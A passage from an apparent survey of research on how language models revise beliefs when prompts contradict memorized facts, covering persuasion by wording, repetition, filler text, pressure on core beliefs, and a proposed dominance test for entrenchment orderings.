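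Commands, a formal tone and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive forms. Counterfactuals, reports of someone's belief and weak claims ("might be") were among the least persuasive. Many of these differences are reasonable, since a reference book is better evidence than the word of someone's brother, and the counterfactual "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" doesn't assert that London is the capital of France. Sentences that began with "Suppose" were also persuasive, but a model that follows one may only be reasoning as the user asked.

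Models also tended to accept claims in two other forms, which were among the most effective: the tone people use with small children ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") and an emotional appeal. This is harder to defend, because neither makes a claim more likely to be true. Du and colleagues tested how consistently each form ranked above or below the others, so their ranking doesn't show how large the effects are.

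Changing only how a prompt asks for the answer can greatly change a model's retention rate. Fouilhé and colleagues put a false sentence about a capital at the start of every prompt and tried five endings. Qwen3-14B's retention rate was 0% when the prompt ended with a question, 71% with "The capital of Poland is" and 95% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The gap between a model's highest and lowest retention rates was 7 to 16 points in the GPT-2 models, 23 to 90 in Pythia and up to 95 in Qwen3.

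The different endings may lead a model to answer different questions. A text followed by "Q:" and "A:" resembles a reading test, in which the right answer is the one in the text. "Of course" usually introduces something that everyone knows. But this can't explain every difference. "Poland's capital is" and "The capital of Poland is" have the same meaning and tone. When the possessive version came straight after the false sentence, the Pythia models strongly favored the true capital. With 128 tokens of unrelated text in between, the possessive had the opposite effect.

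Longpre and colleagues tested equivalent wording by replacing a name with another name for the same person, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The replacement made nothing in the passage false, yet the model switched to some other answer at least 15% of the time. That figure is too high, because in a sample of 40 such answers, 40% were the original answer in a slightly different form, which the strict scoring had missed. Correcting for this leaves about 9%. The replacements also made some of the passages harder to read. Human graders picked out the right answer in 80% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

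### Repetition and filler text

Repetition is a cleaner test because a second copy of a sentence adds no content. With one copy of the false sentence, the seven Pythia models preferred the false capital in 29% to 96% of cases. With two copies, the range was 85% to 97%, and further copies made little difference. A second copy makes a typing error less likely, but the chance of one was already too small to justify such a large change. The prediction that repetition changes little is wrong for Pythia.

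*Task Matters* tested repetition in newer models by printing a contrary passage several times, until it was as long as a version with an added explanation. Repetition helped about as much as the explanation, or more, when the models had to answer from the passage, and it distracted them less when they had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. If repetition had made the models believe the passage, it should have harmed their answers from memory more. Repetition may instead make the text easier to copy when the task calls for copying.

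Text unrelated to the question can matter as much as a second copy of the false sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. The table shows the change in how often some of the models preferred the false capital.

| Model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | +63.8 |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning-8B | +22.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +18.2 |
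| Qwen3-4B | −28.2 |
| Ministral-3 Base-3B | −38.8 |

The effect differs in sign between model families and even within them. It also depends on where the text about plants appears. Pythia-2.8B preferred the false capital 41% of the time when that text came before the false sentence and 93% of the time when it came after.

Pythia-2.8B was probably copying a city from the prompt, regardless of what the prompt meant. The filler had a similar effect when the prompt didn't make the false claim, so it can't have worked by making that claim more credible. After sentences such as "The capital of Poland is not London", the model preferred the city in the prompt 9% of the time. When the text about plants followed those sentences, it did so 64% of the time.

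Another kind of filler listed true capitals of other countries. In six of the seven Pythia models, 128 tokens of this filler made the model less likely to accept what the text gave as Poland's capital. Under Bayes' rule, the models should have become more likely to accept it, because a text that is right about other countries deserves more trust.

Irrelevant text can displace a memorized answer without contradicting it. Xie and colleagues gave models a single passage unrelated to the question. ChatGPT then gave its memorized answer only 9.8% of the time and usually chose "uncertain". Llama2-7B gave its memorized answer 6.3% of the time and chose an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time. Choosing "uncertain" makes sense if the task is to answer from the passage, which didn't contain the answer, but no reading of the task justifies choosing an irrelevant answer.

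### Several passages at once

When the prompt contained one passage for the memorized answer and one against it, the eight models kept the memorized answer on 43% to 65% of the PopQA questions, far more often than with contrary passages alone. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But Bayes' rule suggests that the models gave their memorized answers too little weight, unless the contrary passages were stronger. Two equally strong opposing passages cancel out, so a model that assigned the memorized answer a high probability beforehand should keep it almost every time.

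The order of the two passages should make no difference under Bayes' rule, or under Shenoy's rule for ranks, because both add up the evidence. GPT-4 came close to this standard, and order changed how often it kept its memorized answer by less than two percentage points. Llama2-7B kept its memorized answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. PaLM2 also favored the later passage, while ChatGPT slightly favored the earlier one. An agent that revised its beliefs after each passage, as AGM theory describes, would always end up with the later claim, so it would never favor the earlier one as ChatGPT did.

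Splitting up the evidence can also change the result. Some questions in StrategyQA, a multi-step reasoning dataset, come with separate facts that Xie and colleagues had merged into one passage. When they presented the facts separately, ChatGPT switched to the opposing passage, which was still in one piece, in 38.2% of cases. A rational agent should treat the two formats alike, because a list of facts has the same logical content as a paragraph that joins them with "and".

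### Commitment and instructions

Jeripity Venkata tested five models with a false sentence alone, with a false sentence after their own answer, and with an instruction to use their own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Instructed to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
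| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The instruction affected Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini far more than anything else in the study. Gemini had seemed almost unable to reject false sentences, but it rejected most of them when told to use its own knowledge. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the document's answer essentially every time.

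The last column needs some caution because it comes from 100 questions instead of 450, and because the prompt warned that the document might contain errors, which alone could have reduced the models' trust in it. The percentages also appear to leave out answers that matched neither the document nor the model's own earlier answer. The breakdown by popularity implies that Claude gave the document's answer to 5 of the 100 questions, but its reported 7.6% corresponds to 5 out of 66.

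GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek accepted the false sentence more often when the user's message reminded them of their earlier answer than when that answer appeared as their own turn in the conversation. GPT-5.5 accepted it 98.2% of the time with the reminder and 84.0% with the answer as its own turn. For DeepSeek, the rates were 80.2% and 53.4%. The second version also mentioned that a new source disagreed, so the two prompts were not quite equivalent. Jeripity Venkata suggests that commercial models treat the reminder as the user's claim, not as their own commitment.

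Popularity still has an effect when models are told to use their own knowledge. Llama followed the document on 56% of questions about obscure subjects and 27% of those about famous ones. DeepSeek did so on 76% and 39%, respectively. The other three models provide little evidence of this effect. Claude's rate was 11.8% for obscure subjects and 0% for famous ones, but the 11.8% represents only four questions.

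A passage can still influence a model that has been told to answer from its own knowledge. *Task Matters* gave GPT-5.2 this instruction with whole passages instead of single sentences. The model's accuracy was 89.2% with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an implausible contrary one and 33.7% with a plausible contrary one. The questions came from collections in which real sources disagree, so the model may sometimes have had good reason to reconsider. Memory can also influence a model that has been told to rely only on the passage. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contrary passage than with a supporting one.

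### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

All these rates count answers, so they miss any change that leaves the most probable answer in place. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the change in the probabilities instead. For a question *q* and a context *c*, the persuasion score is

ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) × log [*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)]

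where the sum runs over all possible answers *a*. The score is zero if the context changes nothing. Suppose a model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1 before it reads any context. A context that changes these to 0.6 and 0.4 has a score of 0.31, although Warsaw is still the more probable answer. One that changes them to 0.2 and 0.8 has a score of 1.36.

The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

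χ(*q*) = Σ *p*(*c*) × ψ(*c*, *q*)

It measures how easily text in general moves the model's answer to that question. This makes it a natural, if rough, inverse of entrenchment.

Neither score records the direction of a change, so a passage that makes a model more confident in Warsaw also counts as persuasive. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) address this with a score that measures how far a context moves the answers towards a chosen target.

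Du and colleagues calculated their scores for six Pythia models, using 122 kinds of question about real and invented people, places and things. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, real subjects were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 kinds of question in open form and 61 in yes-no form. This partly compares revising a fact with learning one, because a model has no memorized facts about an invented person. Among real facts, those that appeared more often in the Pile tended to be less susceptible, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

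They also compared two phrasings of each question. The scores hardly varied between two yes-no phrasings but varied a lot between two open ones. The small variation between the yes-no phrasings is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter there, because susceptibility can't exceed about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the answer can only be yes or no, which leaves little room for variation. The larger variation between the open phrasings doesn't show that the ranking of subjects changed, since every subject could become more susceptible under one phrasing and keep its rank.

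### Whether one ordering persists

Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. They are clearly right about retention rates, since no single rate describes a model that keeps 0% of its memorized capitals with one prompt and 95% with another. Their results also count against AGM theory as an exact description of the model. If equivalent inputs lead to different beliefs, the model violates extensionality, and no entrenchment ordering can fit it perfectly.

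A defender of entrenchment can replace the strict rule with a weaker one. A prompt's wording may change which question the model answers ("What does this text say?" or "What is true?") or how much evidence the text provides, without changing which beliefs are firmer. On this view, the prompt affects how readily a model accepts false sentences in general, but the model still accepts those about famous subjects less readily than those about obscure ones.

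Jeripity Venkata's results allow a rough check of whether a change of prompt shifts the log odds of accepting a false sentence by the same amount for every fact. If it does, the ratio between the odds for obscure and famous subjects will stay the same across prompts. Llama is the best of the five models for this check because its acceptance rates for famous subjects were well below 100% under every prompt. The last column gives its odds for obscure subjects divided by its odds for famous ones.

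| Prompt | False answer, obscure | False answer, famous | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 94.7% | 72.0% | 6.9 |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.0% | 52.7% | 4.1 |
| Own answer earlier in the conversation | 84.6% | 53.8% | 4.7 |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 55.9% | 27.3% | 3.4 |

Llama's rate for famous subjects fell from 72% to 27%, but the ratio stayed between about 3 and 7. The lowest ratio comes from only 67 questions, so the true value could be from about 1 to 9. These figures fit an ordering that persists while the model's general tendency to accept text changes. But they are averages over groups of questions, so individual facts within a group could change places in the ordering from one prompt to another without affecting the ratio. The figures also partly reflect how few of the obscure answers Llama had memorized.

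The defender's reply covers most of the results in which the prompts differ in meaning. Fluent passages and appeals to authority offer more evidence. Suppositions and instructions change the question, and "Of course" probably does too. The model's own earlier answer is harder to explain this way, because repeating stored information shouldn't count as new evidence, but that answer may change how the model interprets its task.

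The reply doesn't cover the results in which the content stays the same: the second copy of a sentence, the text about plants, the order of two passages, the division of a paragraph into separate facts, and the possessive. A defender could attribute these results to errors in reading the prompt, much as Levi separates what someone is committed to believing from what they actually believe. That keeps the ordering, but it then predicts a model's answers only for prompts that cause no such errors. Unless researchers can identify those prompts in advance, they can explain away any result that conflicts with the ordering.

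Evidence from inside models only partly supports the idea of an underlying ordering. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) disrupted a small part of Qwen3-8B's internal activity that has almost no direct effect on the choice of the next token. On questions with an altered passage, the disruption reduced how often the model preferred the passage's answer to the true one from 88% to 22%. Its accuracy on questions without a passage fell by no more than two points. Using context and recalling facts are therefore at least partly separate, as the reply requires. But the disruption made an arbitrary third answer more probable by almost the same amount as the memorized one. In earlier experiments, by contrast, removing context heads had brought memorized answers back, so the result depends on which part of the model researchers disable.

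Researchers would have to follow individual facts across prompts to tell whether the question format hides an order in which facts give way. Qwen3-14B is a good candidate for this test. When the prompt ends with a question, the model replaces nearly all its memorized capitals with the context's answer, and frequency has no visible effect. When the prompt ends with "The capital of Poland is", it replaces more than a quarter of them. If these belong mostly to rarely mentioned countries, the question format was hiding an order. A random selection, or one that changes completely under another ending with a similar replacement rate, would mean that no such order exists.

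Many of the results that the reply can't cover come from older or smaller models. Fouilhé and colleagues measured the effect of a second copy only in Pythia, and the order of passages hardly affected GPT-4 even in 2023. But the text about plants that Fouilhé and colleagues used also shifted the answers of the much newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models by as much as 39 points.

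## Whether models protect central beliefs and follow a change through

Most conflict experiments challenge one fact and check one answer, but entrenchment is about how beliefs fit together. If models have anything like Quine's web of belief, they should give up peripheral beliefs before central ones. A model that gives up a belief should also change the beliefs that depended on it and leave the rest alone.

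### General facts and contrary observations

Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, made an early attempt to find a core of beliefs that models protect. They took general facts from a collection of school science and had GPT-3.5 write a contrary observation for each, and explanations that would let the fact remain true. After checking the results by hand, they had 1,709 cases. In one, the fact is that young amphibians live in water, and the observation is of a young amphibian living on land.

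Each case appeared in three tasks. In the explanation task, the model saw the observation and chose between two explanations: young amphibians do not live in water, or conditions such as food and shelter on land had influenced where they lived. In the revision task, it chose which of two statements was more likely to need revising: that young amphibians live in water, or that no unusual predators or competitors were driving them onto land. In the third task, the model wrote its own conclusion. The table shows how often some of the models protected the general fact.

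| Model | Choosing an explanation | Choosing what to revise | Writing a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 15.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.7% | 23.2% | 15.0% |
| Phi-2 | 90.9% | 62.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 64.3% | 42.8% | 38.4% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83.1% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| Flan-T5-Base | 61.0% | 81.3% | 6.0% |

These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the gap between the first two columns is still useful. It means that in at least 64% of cases, GPT-4 protected the fact when explaining the observation but gave it up when choosing what to revise. If the two tasks pose the same choice, no single entrenchment ordering can account for both answers.

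People protected the facts more consistently, but only ten took part, five in each task, with 100 cases each. In the explanation task, all five protected the fact more than half the time, and two did so in over 95 cases. In the revision task, three protected it more than half the time, and the other two still did so more often than the GPT models. One or two unusual participants could have changed these results considerably.

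A larger set of human studies seems at first to contradict it. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave 62 people a series of problems. Each contained a general rule (people who are worried find it hard to concentrate), a particular fact (someone was worried) and an observation that conflicted with the two together (that person could concentrate). In 83% of the explanations that could be classified, people changed or dropped the rule and kept the particular fact. A typical explanation was that some people cope well with worry.

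But the two studies classify this kind of answer in opposite ways. Vasileiou and colleagues count an exception as a change to the rule, whereas Kim and Thorne count a special condition as protecting the general fact. People in both studies may therefore have responded in much the same way, by accepting the observation and limiting the rule just enough to allow for it.

### Entrenchment or obedience to the observation

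The revision task may be a poor test of entrenchment, because accepting the observation often determines the answer. If "young amphibians live in water" means that all of them do, a single one living on land makes it false, even if predators explain why it was there. The success postulate requires an AGM agent to accept the observation, so the agent would have to revise the general statement even if its beliefs about biology were deeply entrenched. If the statement only describes what young amphibians normally do, the agent doesn't need to revise it at all.

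The same problem arises when the general fact is that the moon is the closest celestial object to the Earth and the observation is of something closer. The model could instead revise the statement that no unusual asteroids or comets are passing by. But an asteroid passing closer than the moon would still make the general fact false, at least temporarily.

In other cases, the model has a real choice of which statement to revise. GPT-4 was told of an observation that the kidney is not in the abdomen. It could revise either the statement that the kidney is in the abdomen or the statement that the observation contained no mistake. It preferred to revise the first, whereas most people would suspect a mistake in the observation.

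Kim and Thorne compared two sets of 125 cases. In one set, the model could protect the fact only by doubting the observation; in the other, it could appeal to an outside condition. In both the explanation and the revision task, models protected the fact less often when doing so required doubting the observation. Kim and Thorne suggest that models aren't used to denying statements in a prompt. Such a habit is a matter of acceptance policy, and a model could have it whatever its entrenchment ordering.

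The results for Flan-T5, a family of instruction-tuned Google models, also suggest that the revision task does not measure how firmly models hold central beliefs. As the models grew, they protected the fact more often when explaining (from 61% to 83%) and far less often when revising (from 81% to 7%). A change in how firmly they held central beliefs is unlikely to explain both trends. More likely, the larger models understood the revision question better and took it to ask which statement the observation contradicts.

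Even a perfect score wouldn't show that models protect central beliefs, because a general fact may not be central. The collection includes "Cardboard is always nonmagnetic," for example, and hardly anything else depends on that fact. The alternative in each case was also a condition invented for the test, not a peripheral fact that the model had memorized.

In one experiment, Kim and Thorne trained GPT-2 on the negations of both general and particular facts. By the end, the model had given up the two kinds about equally often, though it gave up the general ones faster at first. This is evidence against a protected core of general facts in GPT-2, but the experiment changed the model's weights, which can affect a fact differently from contrary text in a prompt.

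### Well-established facts under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose better candidates for central beliefs. They tested five propositions: the Earth is round, the Apollo astronauts landed on the moon, evolution is true, 2 + 2 = 4, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They distinguish how certain a belief is from how central it is, and chose these five because many other beliefs depend on them. (They regard the one about Madrid as the most peripheral.)

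The tests covered eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model began by rejecting a false claim such as "The Earth is flat". It then faced sustained conversational pressure that included no evidence against the true proposition.

Under this pressure, the models could be led to withdraw all five propositions, either by endorsing the false claim or suspending judgement. The older models usually gave way within three to eight turns. The newer ones took longer, and some resisted kinds of pressure that had worked on all the older models, but they all eventually gave way.

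According to Sokol and colleagues, the models defended a proposition as long as they could answer the latest objection and withdrew it when they couldn't. Sokol and colleagues contrast this with how people are thought to treat their most basic beliefs. Someone who can't find the flaw in a clever proof that 2 + 2 = 5 will usually still assume the proof is wrong. The models were led to a point where a proposition conflicted with something they had accepted earlier in the conversation. If the proposition had been more entrenched than that newer commitment, they should have given up the commitment instead.

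However, the study can't show whether models protect central beliefs more than peripheral ones, because it didn't test peripheral beliefs under the same pressure. A model that gives up its belief about the Earth's shape after eight turns would still fit the prediction that central beliefs are better protected if it gave up equally certain but unimportant facts after two.

The scoring also doesn't show how often the models gave way. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so in any of them. If the runs were independent, a model that gave way 20% of the time would have a 67% chance of being counted (1 − 0.8⁵). They also don't separate suspending judgement, a much smaller change, from endorsing a falsehood. They didn't put people through the same conversations, so the contrast with human belief is a prediction from earlier literature.

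The missing comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers could pair each central fact with a peripheral one that appears about as often in training and that the model states with the same confidence, then apply the same pressure to both and report how often each gives way. If the rates were equal, frequency and confidence would be enough to explain the resistance, but if the central facts gave way less often, centrality would have an effect of its own.

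### Dropping a conclusion when a premise arrives

The other prediction concerns what happens after a belief changes. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*, built a dataset called Belief-R to test this. A typical question begins with two premises:

- If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
- She has an essay to finish.

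The model should conclude that she will study late in the library. It then receives a third premise. Most people withdraw the conclusion when this premise is "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", since the library might be closed. They keep the conclusion when it is "If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library", because textbooks are only another reason to go. The psychologist Ruth Byrne introduced this design in 1989 to study human reasoning.

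Belief-R has 1,074 questions where the model should withdraw its conclusion and 670 where it should keep it. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds of question. The best models scored about 50%. Many of the smaller open models almost never withdrew a conclusion, and models that were better at withdrawing conclusions when they should tended to be worse at keeping the ones they should have kept. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

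The best models scored about 50%, about the same as a model that ignored the third premise. Such a model would never change its answer, so it would get every "keep" question right and every "withdraw" question wrong, for an average of 50%.

But ignoring the third premise is defensible. The question asks what necessarily follows, and the original premises, read literally, still entail that she will study late. The third premise doesn't contradict anything, so the vacuity postulate of AGM theory requires the agent to add it and keep the conclusion. Wilie and colleagues took their correct answers from human judges, using only questions on which at least four of five agreed. People evidently take the opening premise to mean that she will normally study late if she has an essay. A model may therefore score low on Belief-R because it interprets "if" more strictly than people do, not because it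 fails to revise.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by deriving the correct answers from explicit rules with exceptions. Its questions also use invented words such as "Kitylu", so models can't answer them from memory. The model receives new information one piece at a time and, after each piece, answers whether a conclusion still holds. For some questions, it also classifies the new information as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect.

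In reasoning about default rules, GPT-5.1 revised its answer correctly on only 3.5% of the turns where new information defeated a conclusion it had accepted. GPT-5-mini identified 95.4% of these updates as weakening the conclusion, but gave the correct revised answer only 20.3% of the time. This suggests that a model can identify evidence as weakening a conclusion and still fail to revise its answer correctly.

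That interpretation needs some caution because the models' recognition depended on question order. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the update's effect before asking about the conclusion, Gemma-4-31B's recognition of weakening updates fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. The failure to revise also depended on the task. When the rules concerned properties that pass down through a hierarchy of categories, GPT-5-mini was almost equally accurate on supporting and defeating information.

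Reasoning before answering may remove most of the problem. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on default-rule updates that supported its current conclusion than on those that defeated it. With reasoning, the gap was less than one point.

### Withdrawing the evidence for an answer

Taking back a premise calls for contraction. When a conclusion loses one source of support, the programs Doyle describes keep it if it has another. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether language models do the same.

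In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose candidates A, B and C have scores of 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right answer, now because B has the highest score. In another version, someone else has the highest score, so the model should switch to that candidate.

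Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They also adapted three existing question sets: bAbI, which tests whether a model can keep track of changing situations, and FOLIO and ProofWriter, which test logical inference. The table shows average accuracy before and after the withdrawal. The last two columns are for models that wrote brief reasoning before their second answer.

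| Task | Before | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The candidate task gives the clearest evidence, because every model could solve it before the withdrawal. Low accuracy on FOLIO and ProofWriter partly reflects the models' trouble answering the original questions. On the candidate task, the models abandoned a correct answer more than half the time after the withdrawal, even though the scores still supported it.

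Individual models varied widely around these averages. In the candidate task, Llama 3.1 8B kept the correct answer 91.1% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17.1%, even though Qwen3-14B always switched when it should have.

Some of the models' written reasoning suggests that one cause was treating a loss of priority as disqualification. After the user withdrew a candidate's priority, the model sometimes excluded that candidate and compared only the other two. The conversation may also have influenced the models, because someone who withdraws a statement and repeats the question often expects a different answer.

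Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 points on average when the answer should stay the same. Fine-tuning on the same kind of task produced average gains of 31 to 53 points. But training on the candidate task improved accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points, so the models may have learned to handle that task without learning to reconsider evidence in general.

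Models therefore held on to conclusions too long in Sadhu and colleagues' tests and dropped them too quickly in Park and colleagues' candidate task. This may be because models respond to what a new sentence appears to be about, without working out what depends on it. "Withdraw 'B has priority'" names B and seems to count against B, while an exception several steps away in a chain of rules may not seem to concern the conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to tone. When a conclusion had already been defeated, Llama-3.1-70B labelled irrelevant but negative-sounding updates as weakening it 83.9% of the time.

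People also change more beliefs than consistency requires. In another of the studies by Vasileiou and colleagues, participants saw several specific versions of a general rule and said which beliefs they would keep, drop or alter. On problems where one change would have restored consistency, they made an average of 2.14 changes in the simplest cases and 2.87 in harder ones. The extra changes may be reasonable, because an exception that casts doubt on one case can also cast doubt on similar ones.

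### Carrying a change into memorized facts

All these tests concern beliefs that the model formed from the prompt. Following a change through memorized facts is different because the model has to set one fact aside while still using others. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model must ignore the memorized fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

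The main test used yes-or-no questions about causes, so guessing would score 50%. When the prompt repeated something the models already knew, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right at least 90% of the time. They scored 60% to 75% when the prompt added something new, as in a question about whether rain improves Timmy's health, given that heavy rain makes him eat vegetables. When the prompt contradicted what they had memorized, accuracy fell to about 50%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples helped only slightly with contradictions.

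Yamin and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty combining a contrary premise with stored knowledge, but some of their questions are hard to score. In one, the premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. A model that accepts the premise could answer yes, because cacti grow in deserts, or no, because too much rain kills them. The premise doesn't specify how much stored knowledge about rain the model should give up.

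In these questions, the model also has to suppose something rather than believe it. A model could be bad at supposition and still update well on a credible report, or the reverse. A closer test of revision would be to give the model a credible report that a capital had moved, then ask about things that depend on where the capital is.

### What a rational change would be

The cactus question is an example of a wider problem. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that we often can't say what a model should believe after a change, even if we know exactly what it has learned. They discuss editing a model's weights, a proposed way to correct false beliefs, but much of their argument also applies to information given in context.

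New information often fits several possible worlds. If a reliable source says that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. That statement alone doesn't determine how likely a model should then think it is that Obama is American. Many ordinary corrections leave similar gaps. For example, if we learned that the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, we still wouldn't know where they lived.

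The right response also depends on background beliefs, so two agents can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. To judge whether a model's conclusion is reasonable, researchers would have to know what else it believes, and Hase and colleagues knew of no work on model editing that had checked this. Even when the direction of a change is clear, its size may be unclear. For example, learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but it's hard to say by how much.

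Test sentences usually don't indicate who is speaking or why, which people normally know and use to interpret a statement. "The Space Needle is in London" might come from a reliable news report, a novel or a typing error, and each calls for a different response.

The more that depends on a belief, the harder it is to list what should change with it. Hase and colleagues ask what else would be true if the moon were made of cheese. Perhaps the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or perhaps the whole history of the solar system was different. Researchers testing whether models follow changes through can therefore write reliable answers much more easily for peripheral facts than for central ones.

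Hase and colleagues avoided the problem by training a language model from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata and fitting a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model could calculate exactly how each new fact should change the probabilities of other facts. When they edited a fact in the language model, its probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the Bayesian model's.

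Another objection is that such standards may not apply to a model at all. *Are language models rational?* argues that norms of coherence apply to only some language models. If a model merely continues text in the style of different speakers, inconsistency between its answers may not be a failure of reasoning.

### A test of dominance

We can avoid much of this difficulty by using logical entailment. According to the dominance condition, a belief is never more entrenched than anything it entails, so we can predict an order in which beliefs give way without deciding which ones are central or tracing their effects on the rest of the world.

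Suppose that a model affirms each of these statements when nothing contradicts them:

- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867.
- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867.
- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw or Kraków.

Each statement entails the next. To test dominance, researchers would challenge each one in its own new conversation. They would present a source that denied the statement, then add independent sources of the same quality until the model stopped affirming it. If dominance holds, the model should never need more sources to give up a statement than to give up one that follows from it.

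Suppose a Bayesian agent gives the four statements probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995, or odds of 9, 19, 99 and 199 to 1. If each source has a likelihood ratio of 5 against the statement it denies, the agent divides that statement's odds by 5 for each source. The agent gives up a statement once the odds fall below 1. The table compares this agent with two invented models.

| Statement under attack | Sources needed: Bayesian agent | Sources needed: credulous model | Sources needed: frequency-driven model |
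|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, 7 November 1867 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Warsaw, 1867 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Warsaw | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Warsaw or Kraków | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The credulous model also satisfies dominance, because the condition allows ties, but researchers can't tell from its results how its beliefs are ordered. Many real models accept a single false sentence almost every time, so researchers would have to start the attacks with very weak evidence or measure changes in probability as well as in the final answer.

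The frequency-driven model violates the condition. It gives up the last statement before the others because that statement rarely appears in training text. If real models behaved like this, their resistance to contrary text would depend on how familiar a sentence is, and no entrenchment ordering could describe it.

One chain would prove little, because if the numbers of sources were all different and in random order, they would still fit dominance one time in 24. Researchers could generate hundreds of chains from a database such as Wikidata by replacing Curie with other people. They should also check beforehand that the model recognizes each entailment. Otherwise it might violate dominance only because it didn't notice that being born in Warsaw implies being born in Warsaw or Kraków.

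The same conversations could test whether the model follows a change through. Once it stops answering that Curie was born in Warsaw, it must also stop answering that she was born there in 1867. It should still answer that she was born in 1867, because the conversation gives no reason to change the year. So it is clear which answers should change, unlike in the example of the moon and the cheese.

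No study appears to have tested this. The nearest ones check whether a model's probabilities are consistent at a single point in time. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) compares claims with more specific versions, which should be less probable, and more general versions, which should be more probable. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a similar check for predictions. If one event implies another, the first shouldn't get a higher probability than the second. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests whether model outputs are consistent with implications between facts, but doesn't give the models any text that contradicts those facts.

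Recent models might do well on such checks. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that reasoning models generally satisfy the basic axioms of probability when they give all their probabilities in one conversation. Models that didn't reason first were inconsistent and updated poorly. But a model could give consistent probabilities when asked and still give up its beliefs in the wrong order when challenged, much as GPT-5-mini recognized evidence against its conclusions but didn't change those conclusions.

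Conjunctions could show whether a model's beliefs behave more like entrenchment levels or probabilities. Passing the dominance test wouldn't show this, since a statement is also never more probable than what it entails. Suppose a model believes 20 independent facts, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is about 0.82, or odds of 4.5 to 1, compared with 99 to 1 for each fact alone. If a source with a likelihood ratio of 20 denied a single fact, a Bayesian agent would still believe the fact, at about 5 to 1. If the source instead reported that at least one of the 20 was false, the agent would accept the report, at about 4.5 to 1. Under ranking theory, the conjunction is as firm as its weakest member, so evidence too weak to overturn any one of the facts couldn't overturn the conjunction.

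## Correcting a model's beliefs safely

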